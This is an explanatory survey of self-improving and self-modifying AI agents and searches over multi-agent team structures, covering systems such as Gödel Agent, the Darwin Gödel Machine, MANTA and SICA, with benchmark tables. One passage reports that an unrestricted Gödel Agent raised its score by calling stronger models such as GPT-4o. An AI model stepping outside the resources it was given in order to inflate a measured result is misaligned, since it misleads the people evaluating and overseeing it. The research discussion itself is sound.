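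The proofs are infeasible for an agent built on a language model. A proof that adding a reviewer helps would need axioms that describe how billions of weights respond to bug reports nobody has written yet. Running the old and new versions on a few hundred existing bug reports is much easier and gives a usable estimate of the reviewer's effect. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which introduces the coding agent of that name, calls requiring proof impractical and replaces it with measured improvement. Measurement is a weaker guide than proof, however. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a system's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher.

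Schmidhuber and his co-workers were already testing self-modifications in the 1990s. Their success-story algorithm checked past self-modifications from time to time and undid any that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Like EURISKO, it lacked a good source of proposals. Ren and colleagues credit language models with filling that gap by greatly reducing the number of candidates worth trying.

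### Designs that test their rewrites

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also work on its own source. Its score is then the average result of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. If I₀ is the improver that people wrote, each later one comes from the one before:

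Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

where û is the averaged score and L is the language model, which never changes.

The main test task used strings of ten bits. A hidden subset of the bits determined each string's label, some of the labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, where only 12% of runs gained 3% or more. One improver that GPT-4 produced also did better than the original on five other kinds of task without further changes. It scored 75% on a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT, against 21% for the original, but gained less than two points on an assignment problem.

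Many of the edits in STOP changed the control flow. The original improver asked the model for candidates once and picked the best. Some later versions kept a short list of good attempts and built on each, while others used a genetic algorithm to produce new attempts from old ones. In the formula from the first section, these are changes to H. But the program being edited was very small, and Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that its results surpassed scaffolds designed by experts.

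Hu and colleagues moved from improving one program to inventing whole agents. In their method, Meta Agent Search, a meta agent writes a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. The meta agent can choose everything in between, including how many model calls the new agent makes, what role each call has, and how their outputs combine. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basics such as the call to the model. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code, and checks twice that the idea is new. The system then tests the agent on sample tasks, allows up to five rounds of repair if the code fails, and adds the agent to the archive with its score, even if the score is low.

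On DROP, a reading test, the best agent found this way scored 79.4 out of 100, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, it solved 53.4%, compared with 39.0%. The meta agent did not edit itself, so the procedure for designing agents stayed the same.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed that restriction. Their agent reads its own code from the computer's memory while it is running and overwrites parts of it there, a technique called monkey patching. Each round of improvement ends by calling the improvement function again, and that call already uses the new code. If π is the part that solves tasks and I is the part that makes improvements, a single step changes both:

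(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, r, g)

where r is the score on sample tasks and g is the goal that people set.

With GPT-3.5 solving the tasks, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, about 11 points above the score Hu and colleagues had reported for Meta Agent Search. On DROP and two other tests, its lead was 1.5 points or less. A version without restrictions scored 90.6% on MGSM, mainly because it began asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help, so its score provides little evidence of what a better arrangement of the same model can do. Because the agent was free to edit everything, it could also damage itself. In 100 trials, 14 ended with a worse agent than the initial one, and four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself.

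The designs differ in how much they leave open and in which versions they keep:

| System | What the model may rewrite | What stays fixed | What survives each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver | The model, the tasks and their scoring | One improver |
| Meta Agent Search | The whole task-solving function of each new agent | The model, the meta agent, the framework and the scoring | Every working agent, with its score |
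| Gödel Agent | The task-solving part and the improving part | The model, the goal and the scoring | The version now running, though the agent can go back to an earlier one |

The Darwin Gödel Machine later combined self-editing with an archive. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists other successors to Meta Agent Search. One of them, AgentSquare, recombines ready-made modules, which makes the search more efficient but gives up some of the generality that Hu and colleagues had argued for. MAS-GPT and ScoreFlow train a model to write a new team of agents for each query, so the model that designs the agents is no longer fixed.

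### From expressible to found

Giving an agent more freedom also gives it more programs to search. In Lu's example, an agent that can edit four junctions can write 81 programs, and one that can edit all seven can write 2,187. A repair procedure that tries candidates in a fixed order needs 41 checks on average to find the right program in the smaller set, and 1,094 in the larger one. If each failed check also returns an input on which the candidate was wrong, and the procedure skips every later candidate that would fail on that input, the average for the same 2,187 programs drops to about 10.

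Lu's example is unusually favourable because every program can be checked completely and each failure rules out many other programs. A self-editing agent usually gets only a score, which may not change until the agent has made several edits.

Suppose the small bug-fixing agent's score rises only if three edits are made together. The first saves the raw test results, the second adds a reviewer that reads them and judges the patch, and the third keeps the loop running until the reviewer approves it. On its own, the first edit saves results that nothing uses. The second adds a model call, but the reviewer has no results to read and can't block a patch. The third makes the agent run to its fifty-step limit on every task, because there is no reviewer to approve the patch.

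Suppose also that each edit has a 10% chance of appearing in any one proposal, independently of the others. The chance that a single proposal contains all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, so it would take about 1,000 proposals on average to get them together. If the system keeps intermediate versions that do not yet pay and builds on them, it can collect the edits separately. At about ten tries for each, that makes about 30 tries. If the edits can arrive in any order, the average is lower still, at about 18.

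A system that keeps only edits with immediate gains discards every intermediate version, so it again needs about 1,000 tries to find the combined improvement. At the same 10% chance, an edit that helps on its own, such as a faster search tool, turns up after about ten tries, and the system keeps it. The system will therefore collect many local improvements before it finds the combined one, even though it is allowed to edit every line. Real searches are also short. Hu and colleagues ran theirs for 25 rounds on a set of visual puzzles, and Yin and colleagues allowed at most 30 per run, so 30 tries would roughly fit within these limits and 1,000 would not.

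An archive lets the system return to versions that have not yet raised the score, but it does not identify the promising ones, because a version with one of the three edits scores the same as versions with pointless edits. Suppose that, once the first edit is in place, the system chooses at random among ten versions with the same score, only one of which contains the useful edits so far. Then only one try in ten starts from the right version, and the chance of progress on each try falls from 10% to 1%. The remaining two edits take about 100 tries each, for a total of about 210. That is still far fewer than 1,000, but much of the benefit depends on how the system chooses which version to build on. Meta Agent Search relies on the meta agent's judgement for this choice, showing it the archive and asking for an interesting new design.

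Something like the three-edit case occurred in the search on visual puzzles. The best agent used an elaborate method of giving feedback on draft answers that combined three ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. None of the three had produced a high score when it first appeared. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the archive works. It is suggestive, but the record of one search shows only the order in which the ideas appeared, and a search without an archive might have reached a similar design.

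Other designs can recover from drops in performance without an archive. Performance fell at some point in 92% of the Gödel Agent trials, yet most trials still ended above the starting point, because the agent continued from a worse version or returned to a better one. The success-story algorithm evaluated a change partly by the later changes it had prepared, so later results could justify keeping an edit. STOP kept a single improver, which Zelikman and colleagues thought likely to bias the search.

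### Proposing the combination on purpose

The arithmetic above treats edits as independent accidents, and people who hold the second view can fairly object that a language model does not work like that. A programmer who thinks of adding a reviewer will also give it something to read and make the loop respect its verdict, since the three edits are parts of one idea. Suppose a model has the idea in 5% of its proposals and, once it has the idea, writes each part correctly 95% of the time. The chance of a complete proposal is then

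0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.043

so about 23 tries are enough, even for a system that keeps only immediate gains and has no archive.

The experiments give this reply some support. GPT-4 could write a whole beam search for STOP in a single proposal, even though the steps involved (keeping a list of attempts, ranking them and changing the loop) are of little use separately. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas too, but its code for them was too simple or wrong, as we would expect if it had a lower chance of getting each part right. In another experiment, Gödel Agent had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve how it used the language model, it replaced that code with an ordinary search program, without a series of small gains leading from one method to the other. The new program solved every puzzle.

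In both cases, though, the model applied a known kind of algorithm. GPT-4's beam search resembled Tree of Thoughts, a published scaffold that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, but beam search was already standard. When Yin and colleagues started their agent on the number puzzle with weaker methods and it kept using the language model, it never beat Tree of Thoughts. They concluded that the models of the time made it hard for the agent to improve on the best existing algorithms, and they expected better models to change this. Current models are far stronger programmers, so agents can probably go further now.

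How well a model can plan a combination of agents in advance probably depends on the kind of combination. It can plan a reviewer, its inputs and its veto because the code shows how they connect. It has much less information when the combination's value depends on how the agents behave when run, such as whether a reviewer approves too readily or whether a tester's warning reaches the developer in a form that changes the next patch. The code for such a team can be correct and the team can still perform poorly, so the agent has to run many versions to find out.

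## The view that the organisation of agents must be improved in its own right

A team of agents can fail even when each agent does its own job well, for example when a tester's warning never reaches the developer. According to the third view, improving the arrangement of agents is therefore a different task from improving the agents. A single agent can often be improved just by comparing its output with what the task required. Improving a team also requires knowing what each agent saw, what it passed on, and what the recipient did with it, none of which is included in a score for the finished work.

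### Vertical and horizontal improvement

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, distinguishes two directions of research. Vertical improvement makes an individual agent more capable, for instance through a better model or self-modification. Horizontal improvement improves how a group of agents divides and coordinates its work. Her example of vertical improvement is Hyperagents, a 2026 extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the agent can also edit the procedure that improves it. Her comparison of systems lists Hyperagents with a maximum of one agent.

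Dochkina calls the two directions "orthogonal and synergistic". Progress in one does not bring progress in the other, but stronger agents should gain more from good coordination. Her experiments are all horizontal, and she leaves combining the two directions to future work. She proposes placing self-improving agents under a coordination rule she has already chosen. That experiment could show whether the two gains compound, but not whether the agents would have found the rule themselves.

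The word "vertical" describes how researchers have used Hyperagents, but it also allows a program that starts as one agent to add a second. The division does seem about right for current research. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all self-modifying agents evolve one component and freeze the rest. Work on organisation can neglect the individual agents too, since their example of a system that improves its communication structure keeps every worker agent frozen. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues collected, 51 mainly change assets and 43 mainly change architecture, but the second group includes many that rework only the control code of a single agent. A system called GEA shares experience among candidate agents so that one can learn from another's edits, but the improved agents don't have to solve tasks together.

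Dochkina also gives a reason to expect the usual designs to be poor. Many multi-agent systems copy human organisations, with fixed job titles and a manager who hands out work. People need years to change profession and are paid even when idle, whereas a language-model agent can change its specialism with one instruction, can read everything the group has produced, and costs nothing while idle. An arrangement that suits a software company may therefore suit a group of agents badly, which is a reason to search for better ones.

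### What there is to vary

| What varies | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | A second searcher joins when a question has two independent halves |
| Roles | An agent that wrote code becomes a critic of other agents' code |
| Links | The tester reports to the developer directly, without a coordinator in between |
| Order of work | Two agents that worked in parallel now work one after the other |
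| Visibility of information | The reviewer sees the raw test results as well as a summary |
| Points of checking | A verifier examines each part before another agent combines them |

The links between agents do not fully describe a team, because decision rules can give the same links different authority. For example, a reviewer can have the same links whether its review is optional or mandatory.

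The number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents have 20 possible one-way links, each present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns. If each agent can also take any of five roles, there are more than three billion possible teams, and estimating the quality of one takes many runs. Every system that searches over organisations therefore searches a restricted set, which people choose.

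### Searching before the task begins

*AFlow* (2024) presents a system that represents workflows as code and searches for better ones with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. The system keeps a tree of the workflows it has tried. In each round it makes a weighted random choice among the best workflows so far and the initial template. A language model then edits the chosen workflow's code to change its prompts or reconnect its steps. The system runs the new version, scores it, and records the outcome for later rounds. Keeping the template among the options helps the search avoid getting stuck on one line of development. The template already contains the framework for calling steps and a set of ready-made operators, so the model does not start from scratch.

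Later systems divide or guide this search. *HierFlow* (2026) separates the plan, which splits a task into subtasks, from the code for each subtask. It uses a small tree search to find working code for one subtask at a time and feeds the findings back into the plan. *FlowScout* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph of model calls, tool calls and the dependencies between them, and uses records of earlier attempts at tasks to guide the search.

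AFlow and its successors mostly look for a better arrangement of steps. In *Multi-Agent Design*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) built MASS, a system that improves prompts and topology (how the agents are connected) in turn. MASS has a small set of building blocks. In one, several agents answer in parallel and the system takes the most consistent answer. In the others, a critic reviews an answer, agents debate, one agent summarises a long text, or an agent uses a tool such as a code runner. MASS first improves the prompts within each block. It then searches for a good combination of blocks, up to a maximum number of agents, and finally improves the prompts again with the whole team in place.

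To narrow the second step, MASS measures how much each block helps on its own. Suppose that a single agent scores 60, that debate raises this to 63, and that a critic lowers it to 57. The ratios to the single agent's score are then 1.05 and 0.95. MASS turns such ratios into probabilities with a formula whose temperature, t, controls how strongly it favours the better block. With only these two blocks and t = 0.05,

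p(debate) = e^(1.05/0.05) / (e^(1.05/0.05) + e^(0.95/0.05)) ≈ 0.88

so debate stays in the search space in about 88% of draws and the critic in about 12%.

Real blocks differ about as much as these invented ones. With Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, only debate raised the score, by 3%, and the other blocks left it unchanged or lowered it. Zhou, Wan and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of possible topologies are good. This partly supports the third view, because a team assembled without a search will probably be poor.

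But the same experiments support improving individual agents. On a set of maths problems, better prompts for a single agent raised accuracy more per token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes) than adding agents with default prompts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues advise developers to optimise each agent before enlarging the team. MASS also fixes the order of its blocks as summary, criticism, debate and then aggregation, so it cannot test whether debate works better before criticism.

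### Reorganising between rounds of work

A team of agents chosen in advance has to serve every task of its kind. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes EvoMAC, a system for building whole programs, which instead revises the team between attempts at the same program.

In EvoMAC, an organiser splits the requirements into subtasks and creates an agent for each. These agents write the code in an order that follows the dependencies among the subtasks. A separate testing team writes unit tests from the same requirements, and EvoMAC runs these tests on the code. One agent then reads the failures, reports whether each coding agent completed its subtask and whether it introduced errors, and lists any subtasks that no agent was assigned. Another agent uses this report to remove agents that have finished, revise the instructions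 of those that made mistakes, add agents for missing subtasks, and rebuild the order of work.

EvoMAC thus gets evidence that a final score doesn't provide. Hu, Cai and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier system by 26.48% on simple website projects, by 34.78% on simple game projects, and by 6.10% on HumanEval, a test of writing single functions. It is hard to tell how much of this came from reorganisation, because the same update also rewrites the agents' instructions. The testing team never changes, because the method assumes that writing tests is much easier than writing the program. If a test is wrong, EvoMAC will rearrange a good team to satisfy it.

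A reorganisation in EvoMAC also lasts only as long as the task. Zhou and colleagues contrast it with Meta-Team, whose agents discuss a finished task, pool what each noticed, and carry the resulting changes to the team's membership and rules into later tasks. AgentConductor instead trains a model to draw up a team for each task, so the lasting improvement is in that model's weights.

### Reorganising in the middle of a task

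MANTA, the source of the ladder of levels, plans a team for each task, can rearrange it once during the task, and carries lessons over to later tasks. All its agents run on one model with fixed weights.

A planner, which is a call to the same model, reads the start of the task and a "playbook" of advice. It chooses a single agent, a star, a chain, a debate or a vote, and sets the number of agents, up to five. It may also add a verifier or place a subgroup under one of the workers. Ordinary code expands this short plan into a full specification and rejects the plan if it is invalid.

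The team then works for one turn. Its agents share summaries instead of their full transcripts. Each summary contains an answer, the evidence for it, a confidence level and any unresolved issues. The code enforces the limits on what each agent can see.

After the turn, an auditor inspects the record of the collaboration. It uses fixed rules to check for eleven warning signs, such as agents agreeing despite low confidence, evidence being dropped before the final summary, or two agents carrying out the same irreversible action. A model call may identify other problems, but it must quote the record exactly, and the code discards any finding with an invented quotation. Because the auditor never sees the correct answer, it can report problems in how the agents worked but cannot determine whether their answer is wrong.

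If the auditor finds a repairable problem of medium or high severity, the planner proposes up to three changes. It can add an agent, turn one agent into the head of a subgroup, change a group's pattern, add or remove a link, or change what an agent sees. For example, when parallel agents have repeated an action, the planner usually puts them in a chain so that only one of them acts. Tasks that mainly involve searching instead get a fixed remedy, which reduces the team to the worker that searched the most and gives that worker all the evidence. The team then works for a second and last turn. A vote over the results of both turns selects the final answer, so a good first answer can survive a bad repair.

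In the main configuration, another model call rewrites the lessons in the playbook after every twelve runs, based only on which teams ran without warning signs. One lesson is to use votes for reasoning tasks without tools, because votes had run cleanly in all 35 runs, whereas single agents had run cleanly in none of six. A clean run may still end in a wrong answer, as did 14.2% of the runs that met MANTA's own standard for a good example.

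### What the test of MANTA found

Huang and colleagues tested MANTA with Gemma 4 31B, a Google DeepMind model, on 30 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three runs of each. BrowseComp requires long web searches, StableToolBench tests tool use, PlanCraft tests planning, WorkBench contains multi-step office tasks, and MATH contains maths problems. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of MANTA, a single agent, the best of six fixed teams, and four systems that search for a design beforehand. ADAS in the table refers to Meta Agent Search, and AgentSquare is its successor built from ready-made modules.

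| System | BrowseComp | StableToolBench | PlanCraft | WorkBench | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.4 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 41.1 | 85.6 | 59.3 |
| Best fixed team | 64.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 20.0 | 93.3 | 66.2 |
| AFlow | 12.2 | 66.7 | 21.1 | 61.1 | 96.7 | 51.6 |
| MASS | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 46.7 | 95.6 | 62.5 |
| AgentSquare | 32.2 | 88.9 | 34.4 | 62.2 | 96.7 | 62.9 |
| ADAS | 48.9 | 77.8 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 90.0 | 68.2 |
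| MANTA | 76.7 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 91.1 | 74.0 |

The clearest result is that the arrangement of agents matters a lot even when the model stays the same. A team with a coordinator and discussions among its members scored 30 points higher than a single agent on BrowseComp but 21 points lower on WorkBench. Several agents can search the web at once without interfering with each other, but office tasks include actions that should happen only once. Designs also transferred poorly between benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues swapped the teams that MASS had found for PlanCraft and WorkBench, both scores fell to zero. The cause may be something simpler than poor coordination, such as the wrong tools or answer format.

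MANTA's lead is less secure than its average suggests. ADAS came second, 5.8 points behind on average, and beat MANTA on WorkBench by 66.7 to 43.3. Nearly all of MANTA's advantage comes from BrowseComp, without which the averages are 73.3 for MANTA and 73.1 for ADAS. The samples are also small. One question counts for 3.3 points on a benchmark, and the 5.8-point lead amounts to about nine questions out of 150.

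To find out what produced the gain, Huang and colleagues removed parts of MANTA and tested it on four of the benchmarks, leaving out MATH. The full system scored 71.7. The score fell by 14.2 points to 57.5 when a fixed starting team replaced the planned one, by 10.9 points to 60.8 without repairs, and to 66.7 without the playbook. Planning the team at the outset contributed the most, followed by repair.

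However, some of the 10.9 points credited to repair may come from trying again, because a repair brings a second turn of work and no version received a second turn with its team unchanged. The full system also used about 39% more tokens than the version without repairs. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues allowed zero to three rounds of repair and found that more rounds solved more tasks. But they reran only the failed tasks and kept every success, so the total could not have fallen.

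Most of MANTA's 151 repairs were also simple, with 140 making a single change and none making all three. Of the 162 changes, 68 were the fixed reduction to one searcher, in which the planner makes no decision about structure. On PlanCraft, the auditor recommended a repair in only one of 90 runs, so MANTA's good score there must come almost entirely from the initial plan. Choosing a team to suit the task seems to help, but the evidence that MANTA can diagnose and fix a team mid-task is weaker.

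### Whether code editing can reach the organisation

All of these systems are ordinary programs written by people. MANTA's five patterns, its warning signs and its list of permitted changes are fixed in code, and its playbook opens with principles that the system may reword but not delete. An agent with permission to edit MANTA's source could invent a sixth pattern, which MANTA itself cannot do. Someone who holds the second view can therefore object that the experiments show that organisation matters but do not show that code editing cannot change it.

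The objection is correct, and ADAS strengthens it. Its meta agent wrote plain Python, with no dedicated vocabulary for teams, and still did better on average than AFlow, MASS and AgentSquare. AFlow itself changes the connections between steps by editing code. Zhou and colleagues also note that changing a team may require changing the control code underneath. The third view would be false if it meant that editing code could never improve an organisation.

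Its defenders can give up that claim and still reply that an improvement procedure tends to improve whatever it has evidence about. A self-editing agent that receives one score for each version of itself cannot tell a bad handoff from a bad prompt, and it can usually find a better prompt or tool with less effort. EvoMAC and MANTA instead examine what each member of the team did. This had some value in MANTA, where runs that the auditor passed were correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% when it recommended a repair. It worked much less well when agents reasoned badly. The auditor passed 42 of the 117 runs with wrong answers, including nearly all the failures on PlanCraft and MATH.

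A second part of the reply is about when the team is chosen. ADAS settles on one design for a whole benchmark, and its design for BrowseComp had a single reasoning agent with no independent way to search, while MANTA could choose several searchers for one question and a single agent for the next. But a self-editing agent could add a planner to its own program to make this choice for each task, and it could add an auditor as well. The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than the view's name suggests, which is that organisation needs its own kind of evidence and perhaps its own place in the search. A self-editing agent could in principle supply both.

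## What agents have changed when they rewrote their own code

Since 2025, researchers have run several agents that could edit almost all of their own code. Some of these agents have a record of the changes they kept, and most of those changes improved tools. Fewer changed the control flow, usually by adding another attempt or a review before submission. Very few changed which agents existed or how they communicated.

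### A team that mostly improved its editor

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is a useful test of whether an agent will reorganise itself, because it started with several agents in separate roles. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave it a main agent that could look at files but had to delegate all substantive work to sub-agents for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. An overseer, which was another model call, checked about every 30 seconds for loops or drift and could cancel a sub-agent. SICA could edit this whole structure, along with its prompts and its few basic tools.

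Most of the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the best version so far read the archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement, and wrote it into a new version. "Best" meant the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

where cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds, and a task that ran out of time earned half. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench from which people had removed the unsolvable tasks, success rose from 17% to 53% in round 14. The whole run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

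Robeyns and colleagues list fourteen updates from this run, twelve of which created or refined tools. At first SICA could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it wrote a "smart editor" that chooses among several ways of editing, then improved that editor over many rounds. It also built a tool that parses code to find where a function is defined. Another update only simplified some tests. The tenth update made the only clear change to control flow, having the main agent detect file-editing tasks and route them differently. None of the fourteen added or removed a sub-agent, or changed what information the sub-agents passed to each other.

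The formula for U probably contributed to this. Suppose SICA had introduced a reviewer that added $1 and 30 seconds to each task. The extra expense and the extra time would each lower U by 0.025, so the reviewer would have to raise the success rate by ten percentage points to keep U from falling. A faster editor improves the cost and time terms even if the agent solves no additional tasks.

In a second run, SICA did add something like new roles. Robeyns and colleagues gave it competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and its additions included a geometry specialist, an independent verifier and a cross-validator, as well as a symbolic calculator. Scores barely changed. SICA's reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the initial team averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent handed the question to the reasoning agent. Robeyns and colleagues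 suspect that some of the added components interrupted reasoning that the model would have handled better alone. The new roles were therefore of little use on questions that a single model already answered well.

### Where the control flow changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one agent, which had a command line and an editor that could only view or replace whole files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code, but it could not change the archive of agent versions or the rule for choosing which version to edit next. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that people also wrote the step that generates the instructions for each self-modification, and that the agent could not change this step.

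In each of 80 rounds, DGM picked a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few working children. The parent studied logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposed a feature and implemented it. Any new version that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, however low its score. After about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

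Some of DGM's improvements were again to the editor, which could now show selected lines and replace a given string. DGM also changed its workflow to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account in later ones, and use another model to evaluate the results and select the best. Because that model determines which patch the agent submits, adding it changed the agent's organisation as well as its workflow. The new stages are good evidence for the second view, since nobody had put them into the initial agent.

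Two ancestors of the best version, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A system that kept only immediate gains would have discarded both. However, part of the gain that Zhang and colleagues report may come simply from the extra attempts at each task.

More recent edits to control flow are easier to inspect. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, which starts from DGM's initial agent but runs no benchmark tasks to decide what to keep. In each generation, the model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of the parent, then compares the copies and writes one new version combining the changes that seem to work together. Fixed checks test whether this version runs and calls its tools correctly. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

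In one generation, one copy made the command-line tool report whether a command had failed, another made it read long outputs to the end instead of timing out, and the combined version did both. These are tool changes, like most of SICA's, but ELITE also added a review stage. When the agent finishes a patch, the program now returns it to the model and asks the model to fix any problems or declare the work complete. On a task from the forum software NodeBB, the model used this review to remove three database files, totaling 15,710 lines, that the agent had accidentally left in its patch. The revised patch passed, but nobody had tested the earlier version, so it might have passed too.

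This edit resembles the mandatory reviewer in the small bug-fixing agent from the first section, but it changes less. ELITE's review adds a stage to the workflow without creating a separate reviewer. It runs once, continues from the history of the first attempt, and cannot block submission. Another edit removed a stage by replacing a model call that looked for a project's tests with ordinary code that scans the files.

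### Which version to edit next

The highest-scoring version of an agent does not always produce the best successors, because a lower-scoring version may contain a change that later versions can build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore evaluates each version together with all its descendants. Ren and colleagues trace this grouping to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes how HGM selects which version to edit. HGM counts the tasks solved and failed across each version's clade, meaning the version and all its descendants, and uses these counts to define a probability distribution over the clade's success rate. The distribution gets narrower as results accumulate. HGM then draws a number from each distribution and edits the version with the highest draw. For example, if version A solves 30 of 50 tasks and version B solves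 25 of 50, a rule based on individual scores would select A. But if A's clade has solved 80 of 200 tasks and B's has solved 110 of 200, HGM will nearly always edit B, because its clade has a success rate of 55%, compared with 40% for A's.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true potential of every clade could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Real runs have to estimate this potential from the descendants they have produced.

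Such a rule can reward a half-finished reorganisation for what it leads to, but only after later edits have completed it.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. DGM and HGM usually show the agent a record of one failed task. MGM can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task alongside that of an agent from another lineage. A single failure has many possible causes, and a second record can narrow them down. If a failed task depends on four parts of the scaffold and one is faulty, a guess among the four is right a quarter of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only two of those parts, a guess between them is right half the time.

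Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, such comparisons make a repair more likely. The model treats a scaffold as a list of parts, each right or wrong regardless of the others, so it can't represent an edit whose value depends on how the parts fit together. In experiments with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, MGM raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DGM's 30.7% on that benchmark is out of date.

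### Sorting the changes

The table covers thirteen of SICA's fourteen updates from the coding run, omitting the one that simplified tests. For the other runs, it sorts examples that the developers describe.

| Run | Tools | Prompt or memory | Control flow | Roles and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, coding | Twelve updates to editing, code search and summaries | None | One update, which routes file-editing tasks | None |
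| SICA, reasoning | Symbolic calculator | Unclear | Cross-checking of answers | Geometry specialist and independent verifier, judging by their names |
| DGM | Viewing by line, editing by string replacement | Handling of long contexts | Several attempts, with later ones using earlier ones | A further model picks the best attempt |
| ELITE | Full command output, failure codes, checks on edited files | Guidance on which tests a change affects | Review before submission; code replaces a model call for finding tests | No example |

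Some of these placements are debatable. A cross-validator could be a stage or a role, depending on what information it receives and what it can decide, and its name alone isn't enough to tell which. SICA's list shows the updates it made, but some may not be in its final version, because each new version builds on the best one so far and can skip a recent one that failed.

There is too little evidence to say whether other systems fit the pattern. Liu and colleagues describe MGM's discoveries as "workflow-level", which could mean anything from a new retry rule to a new division of labour. HGM's scores do not show what kinds of edits produced them. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren and colleagues say that Live-SWE-agent, which modifies itself while it works on a task, mainly changes its tools, which would fit the pattern.

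The same problem affects AIDE², which the company Weco announced in July 2026. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that does machine-learning research, so it edits another agent rather than itself. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language review, summarises Weco's account that the system ran unsupervised for eight days and 100 rounds, rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and ended with seven successively better versions. Weco says the result beat a version its engineers had tuned by hand for two years, on three benchmarks the system had not seen. These totals do not show whether the inner agent gained better tools or a different way of organising research. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) noted on 21 July that Weco had not released the code, the data or anything else that would let others replicate the run.

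### Why tools come first

Tool improvements had an early advantage over other changes because the initial agents had limited tools. An agent that can only replace whole files has to reproduce hundreds of lines to change one, which is slow and error-prone. Fixing this helps on almost every task, and the problem is easier to see in the failure logs than a missing division of labour.

Developers' instructions can also keep edits small. ELITE's developers instructed the agent to make focused changes, explicitly ruling out "a broad redesign", and not to stack several full passes over a task. Any stage it added had to replace or simplify existing work. These limits are sensible precautions against rising costs, but they discourage the changes that would turn one agent into a team. We therefore can't tell from ELITE's record whether the agent would have reorganised itself without them.

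SICA had no such restriction, but Robeyns and colleagues report that it struggled to come up with changes that were both new and feasible, and that its first ideas strongly influenced later ones. If it began by thinking about how to store open files efficiently, it tended to produce variations on that theme. SICA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by now. A stronger model might try a wider range of changes, so SICA's preference for editors is weak evidence about what a current model would do with the same freedom.

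The first view therefore has less support than it appears to have from the table. The agents mostly improved parts within an existing arrangement, as one would expect on that view, but their scoring rules and prompts favoured such changes. DGM's choice among several attempts shows that code editing can alter the architecture, although this alteration is modest and also common in hand-built agents.

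### How far to trust the gains

SICA's 53% is the best of many noisy measurements. Its success rate fell to 27% in round 13, then jumped to 53% in round 14, and it averaged about 45% over the last seven versions. If task outcomes are independent, measuring a true rate of 45% on 50 tasks gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of seven equally good versions would score around 54% on average. SICA still improved a great deal from its first three versions, which averaged only 16%. But Robeyns and colleagues attribute part of that low start to the five-minute limit, and say that much of the early gain came from editing files faster and at lower cost.

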